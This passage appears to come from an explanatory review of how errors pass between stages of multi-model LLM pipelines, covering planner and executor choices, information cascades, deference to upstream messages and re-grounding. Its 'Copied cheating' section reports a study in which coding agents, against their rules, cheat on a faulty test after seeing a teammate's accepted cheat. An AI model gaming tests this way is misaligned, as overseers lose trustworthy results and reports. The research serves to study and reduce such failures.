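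| Predictor from 70 to 405 billion | Up to 12% more accurate | Up to 1% more accurate |

The gain depended on the model family. Accuracy on LongHealth rose by 60% with Qwen-2.5 compressors. With the best 7–8-billion-parameter compressors, the pipeline scored four points higher on LongHealth than GPT-4o did when given the records directly, and it reached 97% of GPT-4o's accuracy on FinanceBench. In a regression on both sets of questions, the compressor's family mattered most (Qwen did better than Llama), followed by its size and then the predictor's size.

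He and colleagues also estimated how much of the document each summary preserved, using *mutual information*, the amount that one thing reveals about another. The summary "revenue rose" would fit thousands of filings, so it reveals little about which one the compressor read. "Revenue rose from $400 million to $480 million" fits very few. The estimate compares how probable a summary is given its own document with how probable it is on average across a set of documents:

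mutual information = average of log [ P(summary given its own document) / average P(summary given each document in the set) ]

The mutual information between a document and its summary is zero if the summary is equally probable whichever document the compressor read. With 20 documents it can be at most log 20, which happens when the summary could plausibly have come only from the right document. Summaries by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen compressor had 5.5 times as much mutual information per token (a word or part of a word) as those by the 1.5-billion-parameter one. But high mutual information doesn't guarantee a right answer, because a summary can clearly belong to one patient and still give the wrong year for a diagnosis. About 36% of the compressors' errors were wrong answers in the summary, and the rest were missing answers or missing details.

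The comparison between the stages is uneven because the compressors started at a small size, where models often fail, while the predictors started at 70 billion parameters. Accuracy also improved as the predictor grew from 1 billion parameters to between 8 and 70 billion, and then levelled off. The regression may understate this early gain because it uses standardized parameter counts, which put 1 and 8 billion very close together relative to 405 billion. The results therefore support enlarging the compressor once the predictor is reasonably capable, but they don't show that the first stage matters more at every size.

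In a second experiment, larger predictors did keep helping. The predictor split each research report task into eight searches, then wrote the report from the compressors' summaries. Because it handled both the first and last stages, the gains can't be attributed to either stage alone.

### Reversing the order of three models

Barrak tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro in eight arrangements, including the same three models in opposite orders. In the *simple* pipelines, each stage received the question and the current answer and returned a new answer. The *structured* pipelines used the planner, executor and critic roles described earlier, checked each output and passed it on in a consistent format. Each cell gives accuracy in the simple pipeline, then in the structured one.

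| Models in order | PythonIO | AGIEval | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o, GPT-4o | 73%, 89% | 57%, 77% | 71%, 71% |
| Gemini, Gemini, GPT-4o | 72%, 98% | 91%, 92% | 79%, 82% |
| Gemini, Claude, GPT-4o | 72%, 99% | 87%, 92% | 81%, 84% |
| GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 99%, 99% | 81%, 91% | 80%, 81% |
| Gemini, Gemini, Gemini | 99%, 99% | 92%, 94% | 81%, 85% |

On PythonIO, GPT-4o as the last stage replaced good answers with worse ones. Alone, GPT-4o scored 69% and Gemini scored 99%, but two Gemini stages followed by GPT-4o scored only 72% in the simple pipeline. That is no better than three GPT-4o stages, so the quality of the earlier answers made almost no difference, and the last stage's carry-over factor was close to zero.

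On AGIEval, GPT-4o instead mostly kept the answers from earlier stages. It scored only 44% alone, but the simple pipeline scored 91% when GPT-4o followed two Gemini stages, almost as high as with Gemini throughout. The carry-over factor was roughly 0.7 or higher. Barrak does not establish why GPT-4o overwrote answers on one benchmark and kept them on another.

The best position for Gemini therefore differed between benchmarks. In the simple pipelines, reversing the order to put Gemini last instead of first raised accuracy by 28 points on PythonIO but lowered it by six on AGIEval. A strong last model can still inherit errors from earlier stages. Gemini scored 92% alone on AGIEval, but only 81% when it followed GPT-4o and Claude.

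In the structured pipelines, the order mattered much less. Putting Gemini first yielded four more correct answers out of 263 on AGIEval and nine more out of 283 on LogiQA, and made no difference on PythonIO. GPT-4o no longer spoiled Gemini's PythonIO answers. Barrak recommends Gemini as planner, Claude as executor and GPT-4o as critic, a combination that scored within 1.5 points of using Gemini for all three roles.

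However, much of the improvement on PythonIO can't have come from better handoffs. Claude's accuracy on those questions was 54% alone and 96% as planner, and GPT-4o's was 69% alone and 89% as planner. A planner is the first stage and receives no handoff, so something else must have changed, perhaps the prompt or the way the software read the answers. The structured pipeline with three GPT-4o stages also scored 89%, so its executor and critic didn't improve accuracy overall. On AGIEval, the later stages did help. GPT-4o was right about 60% of the time as planner, and the three-stage GPT-4o pipeline reached 77%.

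The single-model scores are therefore an unreliable baseline. Even in the simple pipelines, three passes of Claude scored 89% on AGIEval, compared with 58% for Claude alone. It is safer to compare pipelines of the same type.

### Strong planners and strong executors

Many agent systems have a planner that decides what to do and an executor that does it. Several experiments suggest giving the planner the stronger model. *IPIGuard* (2025) describes a system that plans an agent's use of tools in advance, to protect it from malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B in both roles, the system completed 35% of tasks when not under attack. Replacing only the planner with OpenAI's o4-mini raised this to 52%.

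*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) found a similar pattern on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. An orchestrator with 8 billion parameters, allowed to reason at length before acting, scored 23.0 with sub-agents of 1.7 billion parameters, 23.0 with 8 billion and 23.6 with 32 billion. Letting the orchestrator reason helped more than enlarging it to 32 billion parameters.

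Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PEAR*, varied both roles on 84 tasks in banking, workplace messaging, travel and office work. They conclude that a weak planner does more damage than a weak executor. The Gemini results support this but also show how much the two roles depend on each other:

| | Executor: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Executor: Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Planner: Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 29.6% | 33.8% |
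| **Planner: Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 40.8% | 64.4% |

Upgrading only the executor added four points and upgrading only the planner added 11, but upgrading both added 35. The better executor added about 24 points when paired with the better planner because it had a better plan to carry out.

The results are less consistent in the other model families. With GPT-5-nano as planner, replacing the GPT-5-nano executor with the larger GPT-5-mini lowered success from 57.7% to 48.7%. With DeepSeek models, changing the planner from V3 to R1 raised or lowered success by about one point, and the same change to the executor raised it by two to four points. Those differences are about as large as the variation between runs. The planner in this system also sees the results of each round and can revise its plan, so its influence doesn't come only from going first.

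In mathematics, the executor mattered far more. In *Efficient LLM Collaboration via Planning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one model wrote a guideline of a sentence or two, and another model, the executor, received both the guideline and the original problem. The table shows accuracy on 500 problems.

| Planner | Executor: GPT-4o-mini | Executor: Llama-3B | Executor: Llama-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
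| None | 73.8% | 42.8% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.2% | 53.0% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3B | 70.6% | 37.6% | 26.0% |
| Llama-1B | 69.6% | 32.8% | 23.2% |

When Llama-1B fills both roles, replacing the planner with GPT-4o-mini adds 13 points, while replacing the executor instead adds 46. A short guideline leaves nearly all the difficult work to the executor, whereas a planner for banking or travel tasks has to choose the right operations. This difference probably explains much of the conflict between the experiments. Weak plans also did some harm, even though the executor was given the problem itself. GPT-4o-mini did better with no plan than with one from either Llama model.

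### Why upgrading one stage at a time can mislead

*Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* describes a case in which each stage needs a different model. The first module finds the row with a given ID in a long table, and the second solves the problem in that row, such as "What is 48 + (10.9 > 10.11)?" The comparison is true and counts as 1, so the answer is 49. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right row but judged 10.9 to be smaller than 10.11. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved the problems correctly but often picked the wrong row. Claude in both modules scored 0%, Gemini in both scored 30%, and Claude followed by Gemini scored 100%.

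If a designer starts with GPT-4o mini in both stages, replacing only one of them with any other model tested brings no improvement. Under the product rule, a better first stage adds nothing if the second stage always fails, so the designer might wrongly conclude from these single replacements that neither stage matters.

The paper's method, LLMSelector, avoids this problem by having a language model judge each module's output separately, so a module can get credit for finding the right row even when the final answer is wrong. It found the best pair after trying ten of the 25 possible combinations. Across six tasks and three kinds of system, it beat the best single model by 5 to 70 points, although the two largest gains came from artificial tables like this one.

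The theory behind the method assumes that the best model for one module stays the best whatever models the other modules use, and that improving one module never harms another. The paper acknowledges that neither assumption always holds. In one debate system, three GPT-4o modules all proposed the same wrong answer to a question. When three different models made the proposals, one was right, and the GPT-4o debaters chose it. The value of a model in one proposing module therefore depended on the models in the other two.

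### When a better stage makes the result worse

Upgrading an early stage can also lower accuracy, because a later stage may have adapted to the old model's mistakes. Suppose the old extractor always swaps this year's revenue with last year's, and somebody has set the calculator to swap them back. If a new extractor gets the order right, the calculator will still swap the figures, turning 20% growth into a 17% fall.

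*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studied this in an image-captioning system. A detector listed words for what was in the image, a language model turned the words into 500 possible captions without seeing the image, and a reranker compared the captions with the image and chose one. Online workers corrected each component's output for 1,000 images, and workers also judged the resulting captions.

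| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. The reranker has the same built-in advantage as the last stages in Ro and colleagues' experiments, but even a perfect reranker can't help when every available caption is bad. For 19% of the images, most workers found no good caption among the top ten.

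Some corrections made the captions worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When workers removed that word, the language model wrote about a person instead, because it assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses. Correcting only the detector's words for activities reduced the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%.

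In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed that improving an early stage can make the final results worse even when the later stage is retrained. They improved a model that helps a self-driving car judge distance from two cameras, cutting its average error from 1.28 to 1.21, and then retrained the detectors that used its output. With one type of detector, the score for finding cars still fell from 39.9 to 38.8, and the score for pedestrians from 34.4 to 27.6.

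The car score fell because the new distance model, though better at close range, was worse farther away, where most of the cars were. The pedestrian score fell, even though the test counted only people within 20 metres, because the detector was also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier. When Wu and colleagues trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new distance model raised the score from 30.5 to 34.2. With perfect distances, the car score would have been 68.1, so the early stage had a large effect on that score even though this particular improvement lowered it.

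A similar reversal occurred with recent language models. Dong and colleagues first used Claude Sonnet 4 as both planner and executor. When they replaced the planner with the larger Claude Opus 4.1, the success rate fell from 84.9% to 80.6%. They did not test why. Nobody had trained this executor on the old planner's errors, so the cause may differ from the one in the captioning system.

### When to spend early and when to spend late

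A stronger early model helps most when its stage still makes many errors and later stages can't recover what it loses. This is true of the compressor and of planners whose decisions determine everything the executor attempts. A stronger last model is the better choice when the last stage does most of the difficult work, as in the mathematics experiment, or tends to overwrite what it receives. When Gemini was placed before GPT-4o, GPT-4o overwrote good answers from Gemini.

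Even when the gains are similar, upgrading the early stage can take less extra money, time or computation than upgrading a later one. Planning usually accounts for only about 20% of the tokens in *IPIGuard*. With GPT-4o-mini as executor, upgrading the planner to o4-mini raised success under attack from 57% to 64% and increased the cost from $6.73 to $7.99. In the GAIA experiments, extended reasoning by the orchestrator added 8% to the running time, compared with 77% for the sub-agents. He and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen compressor needed only 1.3% more computation per LongHealth summary than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, because it wrote much shorter summaries.

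A pipeline can also decide separately for each problem when to use the stronger model. In Lee and colleagues' system, a small model first plans and solves the problem eight times. If fewer than 75% of its answers agree, a large model writes a new plan and the small one tries again. If fewer than half agree this time, the large model solves the problem itself. With GPT-4o as the large model and a small model of 2.4 billion parameters, the system scored 75.8% on the 500 mathematics problems, about the same as GPT-4o alone (75.2%), and cut the cost of using GPT-4o by 45%.

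## Why does a downstream model adopt an error it could have caught?

Agents in failed runs often had evidence against an upstream error and still passed the error on. One possible reason is that relying on an earlier stage is often the best policy.

### When deferring makes sense

Suppose the calculator also gets the filing and can look up the revenue itself. The extractor specialises in this and finds the right figure for 940 of 1,000 filings. The calculator alone would find it for 850, and the two make errors independently. The extractor is then right and the calculator wrong on 141 filings, while only the calculator is right on 51. If the calculator can't tell these cases apart, it should always use the extractor's figure, which raises the number of filings with the right revenue from 850 to 940.

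Deferring to the upstream stage still replaces 51 of the calculator's correct readings, or 6% of them, with wrong ones. So a downstream model that gives up some right answers isn't necessarily reasoning badly. Deferring is a mistake if the upstream stage is less accurate, or if the model's own evidence is good enough to show which answer is right. A calculator that always recognised the correct figure when either stage had it would get 991 filings right.

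### Information cascades

Deferring can go wrong even when everyone reasons well. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who decide one after another, where each has some private information and can see earlier decisions. An *information cascade* begins when the best choice is to copy the previous person regardless of one's own information.

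The Noisy Channel's *Information Cascades Revisited* (2012) gives a classroom example. An urn contains three marbles and is equally likely to be mostly red or mostly blue. Each student in turn draws a marble, looks at it privately, puts it back and announces a guess about the majority colour. Students whose evidence is evenly balanced are assumed to go by their own draw.

Suppose the urn is mostly blue, but the first two students both happen to draw the red marble and guess red. The third student draws blue. From the earlier guesses, this student can work out that the first two draws were red, so the evidence is two reds and one blue:

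P(mostly red) = (2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3) / (2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3) = 2/3

The third student should therefore guess red despite having drawn blue. The fourth learns nothing from that guess, because the third would have guessed red with either marble. The fourth and every later student are then in the same position and also guess red. In the terms used earlier, every stage after the second has a carry-over factor of 1.

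The first two draws are both wrong with probability 1/9 and both right with probability 4/9. If they differ, they cancel out and the third student is in the same position as the first. A long line of students therefore settles on the wrong colour one time in five. If the students showed one another their marbles instead of only announcing guesses, a long line would almost always settle on the right colour.

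Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that people with balanced evidence flip a coin, which makes wrong cascades more common. If each private signal is right with probability p, the chance that a long line settles on the right answer is

p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

For the urn, where p = 2/3, a line of students settles on the right answer 71% of the time, barely better than the 67% a student would achieve alone. Even with p = 0.9, about 6% of lines settle on the wrong answer.

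*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of a choice between two restaurants. People start out very slightly in favour of restaurant A. Of 100 diners, 99 have private information favouring B, but the one whose information favours A chooses first. The second diner's information cancels out the first's, so the second diner falls back on the initial preference and chooses A, and everyone else follows. Banerjee points out that the group might do better if the first few people couldn't see any earlier choices, because each of their decisions would then reveal new information.

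People behave this way in experiments. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) paid participants for correct guesses about an urn, and cascades formed in most rounds where the early guesses matched.

A cascade is easy to break because it rests on very little evidence, no matter how many people have joined it. If the teacher drew one blue marble in front of the class after 50 students had guessed red, the next student to draw blue would have equal evidence for red and blue, and would guess blue. Passing evidence to the next stage of a pipeline along with the conclusions has a similar effect.

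### The same evidence, with and without a message

The students and diners make good use of the evidence they have, and their errors come from what they can't see. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models make good use of evidence they can see. An upstream model, usually GPT-4o-mini, wrote some reasoning and an answer. A downstream model, the receiver, then got the question, enough evidence to answer it, and either the upstream message or a neutral placeholder.

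The experiment used 750 items from five benchmarks and five receivers: GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus. One benchmark, BIRD, involves writing database queries, with a description of the database as evidence. The other four involve answering questions about passages of text. Each receiver first tried every item three times without the message. If it was right at least twice, Gong and colleagues counted the item as one it could solve alone.

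The receivers could solve 2,667 items alone (counting each item once per receiver). With the message in view, they got 297 of these wrong, or 11.1%. The rate was highest where the upstream model made the most errors:

| Benchmark | Upstream answers that were wrong | Right answers overridden, lowest to highest receiver |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 61% | 17% to 32% |
| HotpotQA | 50% | 6% to 13% |
| MuSiQue | 44% | 10% to 22% |
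| DROP | 18% | 2% to 7% |
| 2Wiki | 13% | 1% to 9% |

The highest rate, 32%, was for Kimi K2.6 on BIRD.

The receivers mostly copied the error instead of making one of their own. Gong and colleagues checked 82 overridden answers, and in 77 of them (94%) the receiver had switched to the upstream model's wrong answer. Most of the 82 came from HotpotQA and none from BIRD, so the figure may not apply to database queries. In 29 of the 279 cases with the necessary records, the upstream answer was right, so a few overrides must have had some other cause.

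The average of 11.1% understates the effect of a wrong message because it includes items where the message was right. On HotpotQA, the upstream model answered 100 questions incorrectly. The receiver, GPT-4o-mini, could have answered 62 of them correctly on its own, but it copied the error on 23 of those 62, so its repair rate was 0.39 instead of 0.62.

Still, the receiving model couldn't have avoided most of the errors it copied. On BIRD, GPT-4o-mini copied 93% of the wrong queries, but for 84% of them it couldn't have written a correct query on its own.

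### Do receivers defer at the right times?

On average across the experiment, the messages changed the accuracy of receivers that had the evidence by about −0.6 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. They spoiled about as many answers as they corrected, although in theory an extra message can't make a decision worse if the reader is free to ignore it.

Deferring to the upstream model helped when that model was more accurate than the receiver. On DROP, the upstream model was right 82% of the time, and its messages raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 64% to 87%. On BIRD, the upstream model was right only 39% of the time. GLM-5 could solve 58% of those items alone, but the messages lowered its accuracy by nearly 13 points. The BIRD prompt included a warning that the draft might be wrong but not the upstream model's error rate, so the receiver had no direct measure of how reliable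 that model was.

A better upstream model makes fewer errors for the receiver to copy, but the remaining errors can still mislead it. The reasoning in a wrong message can also help. When Kimi K2.6 was upstream on MuSiQue, its wrong messages lowered the receiver's score by 23 points on questions the receiver could answer alone and raised it by 19 points on the rest. In most cases where a wrong message helped, Kimi's reasoning contained the right answer even though its conclusion was wrong.

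To test whether receivers follow the message's conclusion, Gong and colleagues had another model rewrite each message to reach the opposite one. A right answer became wrong and a wrong one became right, while the rewritten message kept the format and much of the cited evidence. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's scores out of 100, which measure how closely the wording of its answers matched the correct ones:

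| Benchmark and original upstream answer | No message | Original message | Reversed message |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, right | 90.8 | 96.0 | 57.0 |
| HotpotQA, wrong | 57.4 | 37.0 | 66.7 |
| MuSiQue, right | 68.2 | 90.3 | 50.9 |
| MuSiQue, wrong | 11.0 | 8.0 | 50.2 |

On both benchmarks, receivers did much worse with a message whose conclusion had been corrupted than with no message. In all 11 combinations of receiver and benchmark, corrupting the conclusion lowered accuracy and correcting it raised accuracy.

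These rewrites also changed some of the reasoning. In a stricter test, the editing model changed only the final answer and at most one sentence stating the conclusion. This spoiled about a quarter of the answers by GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek on MuSiQue and about 12% on HotpotQA. Kimi changed few of its answers. On BIRD, the three receivers together changed only one answer in 113, even though BIRD had the highest rate of overrides in the main experiment. The analysis in the message may therefore matter more than the stated conclusion when the task is to write a database query.

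### Label, reading order and second attempts

A receiver might defer because the prompt says the message comes from a teammate. Gong and colleagues tested this by changing the description and leaving the message itself alone. The table counts how many right answers each receiver lost on HotpotQA when the upstream answer was wrong:

| Description of the message | GPT-4o-mini (of 64) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (of 64) | Kimi K2.6 (of 70) |
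|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| From a teammate | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| From an unverified tool | 16 | 8 | 3 |
| No source given | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| From a teammate, but evidence takes precedence | 16 | 7 | 4 |

Neither the label nor telling the receiver to put the evidence first made a significant difference. There is too little data on Kimi to rule out a modest effect.

On the four question-answering benchmarks, receivers that had already recorded an answer from the evidence still gave up right answers after reading a wrong message. Answering first should have protected them if they were anchoring on the first answer they saw, as people can. Such anchoring is a concern when clinicians read an AI system's result before examining a scan.

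A second attempt at a question doesn't by itself explain why receivers lose accuracy. Gong and colleagues gave receivers the same two-step review with and without the upstream message. On the HotpotQA items where the upstream answer was wrong, GPT-4o-mini was right only without the message in 34 cases and right only with it in five. For DeepSeek, the counts were nine and zero.

Automatic scoring could also have marked a right answer wrong because the message changed the answer's format. Scoring yes-or-no answers more leniently removed some of the apparent overrides, but not all. In a separate check of 51 overridden answers, none of them yes-or-no, 45 matched the upstream model's wrong answer word for word.

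### Step-by-step reasoning

Asking models to reason step by step, which might make them compare the message with their evidence, hardly changed the override rate for three of four models on HotpotQA. For GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 15% to 32%, though this was not statistically significant. Kimi did better on MuSiQue, where its rate fell from 91% to 45%, but that comparison covers only 11 questions.

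The same instruction worked much better against errors that the experimenters had planted than against those the upstream model had made on its own. DeepSeek's override rate on planted errors fell from 45% to 9%, and Kimi's from 15% to 1%. Experiments that plant errors may therefore overstate how well step-by-step reasoning protects against natural ones.

Two annotators read the written reasoning in 60 cases where DeepSeek or Kimi gave up a right answer. In nearly all of them, the model had cited relevant passages before following the wrong message. One question asked which of two film directors was from the US. DeepSeek wrote that one was born in Connecticut and the other in Hong Kong, and that its teammate "oddly picks" the second, but it then chose the second as well "for consistency".

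In another case, DeepSeek had to find the date of Birmingham City's last win over Aston Villa. Without a message, it correctly chose a cup match in 2010. After reading a message that gave a league match in 2005, it quoted only the passage about that match.

These explanations may not describe what caused the answer, but they make it unlikely that the models failed to find the evidence. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4 are harder to assess because they usually wrote no real reasoning in such cases, even when told to. Gong and colleagues conclude that they can't tell from their data whether a receiver drops its own reasoning or considers both sources and gives the message too much weight.

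### Inside the model

In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) looked for the point inside a model where other agents' claims change its answer. They took 400 multiple-choice questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly with high confidence, then added arguments from three other models, all for the same wrong answer. Llama changed its correct answer on 76% of the questions.

A language model processes text through successive layers, 32 in this case, each of which updates an internal state. Kumarappan and Mujoo ran each question with and without the arguments. They then copied the internal state at a given layer of the run without arguments into the same layer of the run with arguments, a method called *activation patching*. If this restores the right answer, the arguments had already had their harmful effect by that layer.

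Patching at layers 10 to 12 had no effect, since the later layers could still read the arguments. Patching began to bring back the right answer at layer 14, and from layer 18 on it restored about 97% of the lost probability. The arguments therefore take effect mainly in layers 14 to 18. They do so through attention, the part of the model that brings in information from elsewhere in the text. Mistral-7B gave almost the same result.

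This kind of deference seems to come from a model's original training on predicting text, although a common explanation is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of answers may reward a model for agreeing with them. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared four families of models before and after RLHF, presenting the arguments in three ways. In ten of the 12 comparisons, the untuned base model gave in at least as often as the tuned one. The later training sometimes seems to reduce deference. When the arguments appeared as the model's own earlier turns, for example, the base version of Qwen gave in on 92% of questions and the tuned version on 38%.

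Llama gave in more when the arguments appeared as its own turns (98%). This doesn't contradict Gong and colleagues' finding that labels don't matter, because they changed a phrase describing who wrote the message, while Kumarappan and Mujoo changed the chat format that marks text as coming from the user, the model itself or a tool. In an agent pipeline, the downstream model may therefore defer more to upstream output inserted as a tool result than to output placed in the user's message.

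Llama also gave in far less often when one of the three models argued for the right answer. The share of questions on which it gave in fell from 76% to 5% when the arguments were in the user's message, and from 98% to 44% when they were tool output. In a chain where each stage has only one predecessor, no stage receives such a dissenting argument.

This experiment differs from an ordinary handoff because it used small models, three agents that agreed on a planted error, and questions with no supporting passages. The prompt also ended with the opening words of an answer, which forced the model to choose immediately. Without those words, Llama adopted the error on 46% of questions instead of 76%. The layer-by-layer results may therefore not explain why a single message can outweigh evidence in the prompt.

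### Copied cheating

Agents can also copy behaviour that their instructions forbid. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The rules prohibited code aimed at particular tests and required agents to report tasks they couldn't complete. Among agents that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

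Those agents worked in live teams, so some problems may have tempted all of them to cheat. Vaid ran a better test by planting the cheats. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, the main model in the study, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

A mark of approval made a large difference here, although the name of a source made little difference in Gong and colleagues' experiment. Copying fell from 96% to 68% with an added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the record gave the cheat no label, compared with 82% if the record labelled it "accepted". When a faulty gate lets an error through, its approval may therefore encourage later agents to repeat it.

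Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop agents that saw it from cheating too. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Even a rejected cheat showed them a method that worked. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, no agent in the networks cheated, so the spread depends on the task.

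### When removing a message pays

If wrong messages cause the harm, a pipeline could try to correct or remove them. Gong and colleagues first tested this with perfect knowledge of which messages were wrong. Telling the receiver exactly where the upstream answer conflicted with the evidence helped most. A general warning about possible errors helped less, and pointing to the wrong place didn't help at all. Receivers therefore benefited mainly from specific information about the conflict, which someone must find first.

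Removing a wrong message raised accuracy by 10.9 points on BIRD but by only 1.7 on 2Wiki, where the receiver could rarely answer those questions alone. Removing a right message lowered accuracy by 20.7 points on BIRD and 25.4 on 2Wiki. Removal is therefore worthwhile only if the system that flags suspect messages is accurate enough. Let q be its precision, the share of flagged messages that really are wrong, g the gain from removing a wrong message, and c the cost of removing a right one. Removal breaks even when

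q × g = (1 − q) × c, so q = c / (g + c)

For BIRD, this is 20.7 / 31.6, or about 66%. For 2Wiki, it is 25.4 / 27.1, or about 94%.

Gong and colleagues then used a real detector, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the message and the evidence and judged whether the conclusion was wrong:

| Benchmark | Break-even precision | Detector's precision | Accuracy with all messages | Accuracy after removing flagged ones |
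|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 66% | 92% | 40.0% | 46.0% |
| 2Wiki | 94% | 35% | 74.2% | 73.0% |

The detector did badly on 2Wiki partly because only 13% of the upstream answers were wrong, so there were far more correct messages to flag by mistake. Improving the upstream model therefore makes it harder to remove the remaining errors without doing more harm than good. The detector also missed 39% of the wrong messages on BIRD and 56% on 2Wiki.

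The break-even precision could be higher in practice. Gong and colleagues gave receivers ideal evidence, such as the exact passages needed to answer the question. A real search may miss some of them. On HotpotQA, the messages lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by six points when it had the passages but raised it by 34 points when it didn't. A receiver with incomplete evidence would lose more if a correct message were removed, and would be less able to answer alone if a wrong one were removed.

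## What must a downstream stage see to correct an upstream error?

Gong and colleagues' receivers copied some wrong answers even when they had the evidence they needed. A stage with no evidence is much worse off. If the calculator receives only "$440 million this year, $400 million last year", nothing in its input shows that the first figure is wrong. The calculator lacks what Bu and colleagues call *re-derivability*, the extent to which a stage can rebuild what it needs from the original problem.

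### Showing the original problem again

Bu and colleagues tested this on the four-stage strict pipeline for maths problems described earlier. They put a bogus step and a wrong answer into the first stage's output, then showed the original problem again to none, one, two or all three of the later stages, starting with the second. They ran each version on the same 120 problems, with and without the fault. The table gives each version's retention.

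| Model | No stage re-grounded | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Phi-4 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

Llama's strict pipeline solved only 20% of the problems without any fault, so it had few correct answers to lose, and the loss was too small to distinguish from chance. Its high retention therefore doesn't mean it was robust, and the evidence about how much a fault reduces accuracy comes from the other three models. All four are small open models, and Bu and colleagues ran them with extended reasoning turned off.

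Most of the gain came from the first re-grounded stage. With the fault in place, Qwen3-14B solved 25 of the 120 problems when no stage saw the original input, 64 when one did, and 72 when two or three did. Its retention fell between one stage and two because re-grounding the second stage also raised accuracy without the fault, from 70% to 87%. The first re-grounded stage added about 60 tokens per problem to a pipeline that already used about 920, but it would add far more if the original input were a long document such as a company's annual filing.

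This experiment doesn't show that re-grounding one stage is always enough, because the only planted fault was at stage 1 and the first re-grounded stage came right after it. If the calculator makes the mistake, showing it the filing again won't help afterwards, so the writer needs the filing instead. Bu and colleagues also planted the fault at different stages of the strict Qwen3-14B pipeline. Accuracy was 21% with the fault at the first stage, 20% at the second, 33% at the third and 2% at the last, where no later stage could repair it.

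### Content, length and message history

Re-grounding also makes the prompt longer, and a model might do better just because it has more text to process. To rule this out, Bu and colleagues replaced some or all of the problem's words with blanks and gave the result to all three later stages. If length were responsible, a problem made of blanks would help as much as a readable one.

It didn't help at all. With every word blanked out, Qwen3-14B solved 19% of the problems, compared with 21% when the later stages received no copy of the problem. As more words became visible, accuracy rose steadily. Here is retention for the same model, this time always divided by the accuracy of the fully re-grounded pipeline without the fault:

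| Share of words visible | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The other models followed the same pattern. Blanks preserve the word count but not the exact token count, so the blanked prompts ranged from 10% shorter to 3% longer than the readable ones. Only Phi-4's were longer, and its retention still fell from 0.71 with the full text to 0.22 with blanks.

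Many agent frameworks pass along the whole message history, but the history alone did not help later stages correct errors in a test by Bu and colleagues. Each stage saw everything that earlier stages had written but not the original problem, and retention was between 0.21 and 0.28 on all four models, no better than in the strict pipeline. The error was in the first message, so the history contained the wrong figure and the work based on it, but not the right figure. In the filing pipeline, a writer with the full history would see revenue of $440 million and growth of 10%, and because these agree with each other, the error could even look confirmed. When all three later stages also saw the original problem, retention rose to between 0.66 and 0.71. Popular frameworks such as AutoGen and ChatDev pass on the task along with the messages, so they fall somewhere between these two conditions.

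An added reviewer also needs to see the original problem. Huang and colleagues had reported that an inspector agent recovered most of the accuracy lost to faults, but their inspector could always see the chat history, including the task. Bu and colleagues compared inspectors that could see the problem with inspectors that could not. On the faulted Qwen3-14B pipeline, an inspector that could see the problem raised accuracy from 21% to 82%, while one that could not changed none of the 120 outcomes. When the Phi-4 pipeline had no fault, adding an inspector that could not see the problem lowered accuracy from 83% to 63%.

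Even a re-grounded stage can follow a faulty message. The fully re-grounded Phi-4 pipeline solved 58% of problems when given the faulty message, and 83% when Bu and colleagues replaced that message with meaningless filler of the same length. It also solved 83% without the fault, so the faulty message accounted for all of the remaining loss. Qwen3-14B did worse with the filler (41%) than with the faulty message (60%), perhaps because the message still contained some useful work.

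Re-grounding also helped much less on some tasks than on others. On problems about moving around a grid, three of the four models kept less than a quarter of their accuracy even when every later stage was re-grounded. On logic puzzles, by contrast, re-grounding raised Phi-4's retention from 0.30 to 0.93.

### Does re-grounding only undo the harm of splitting the task?

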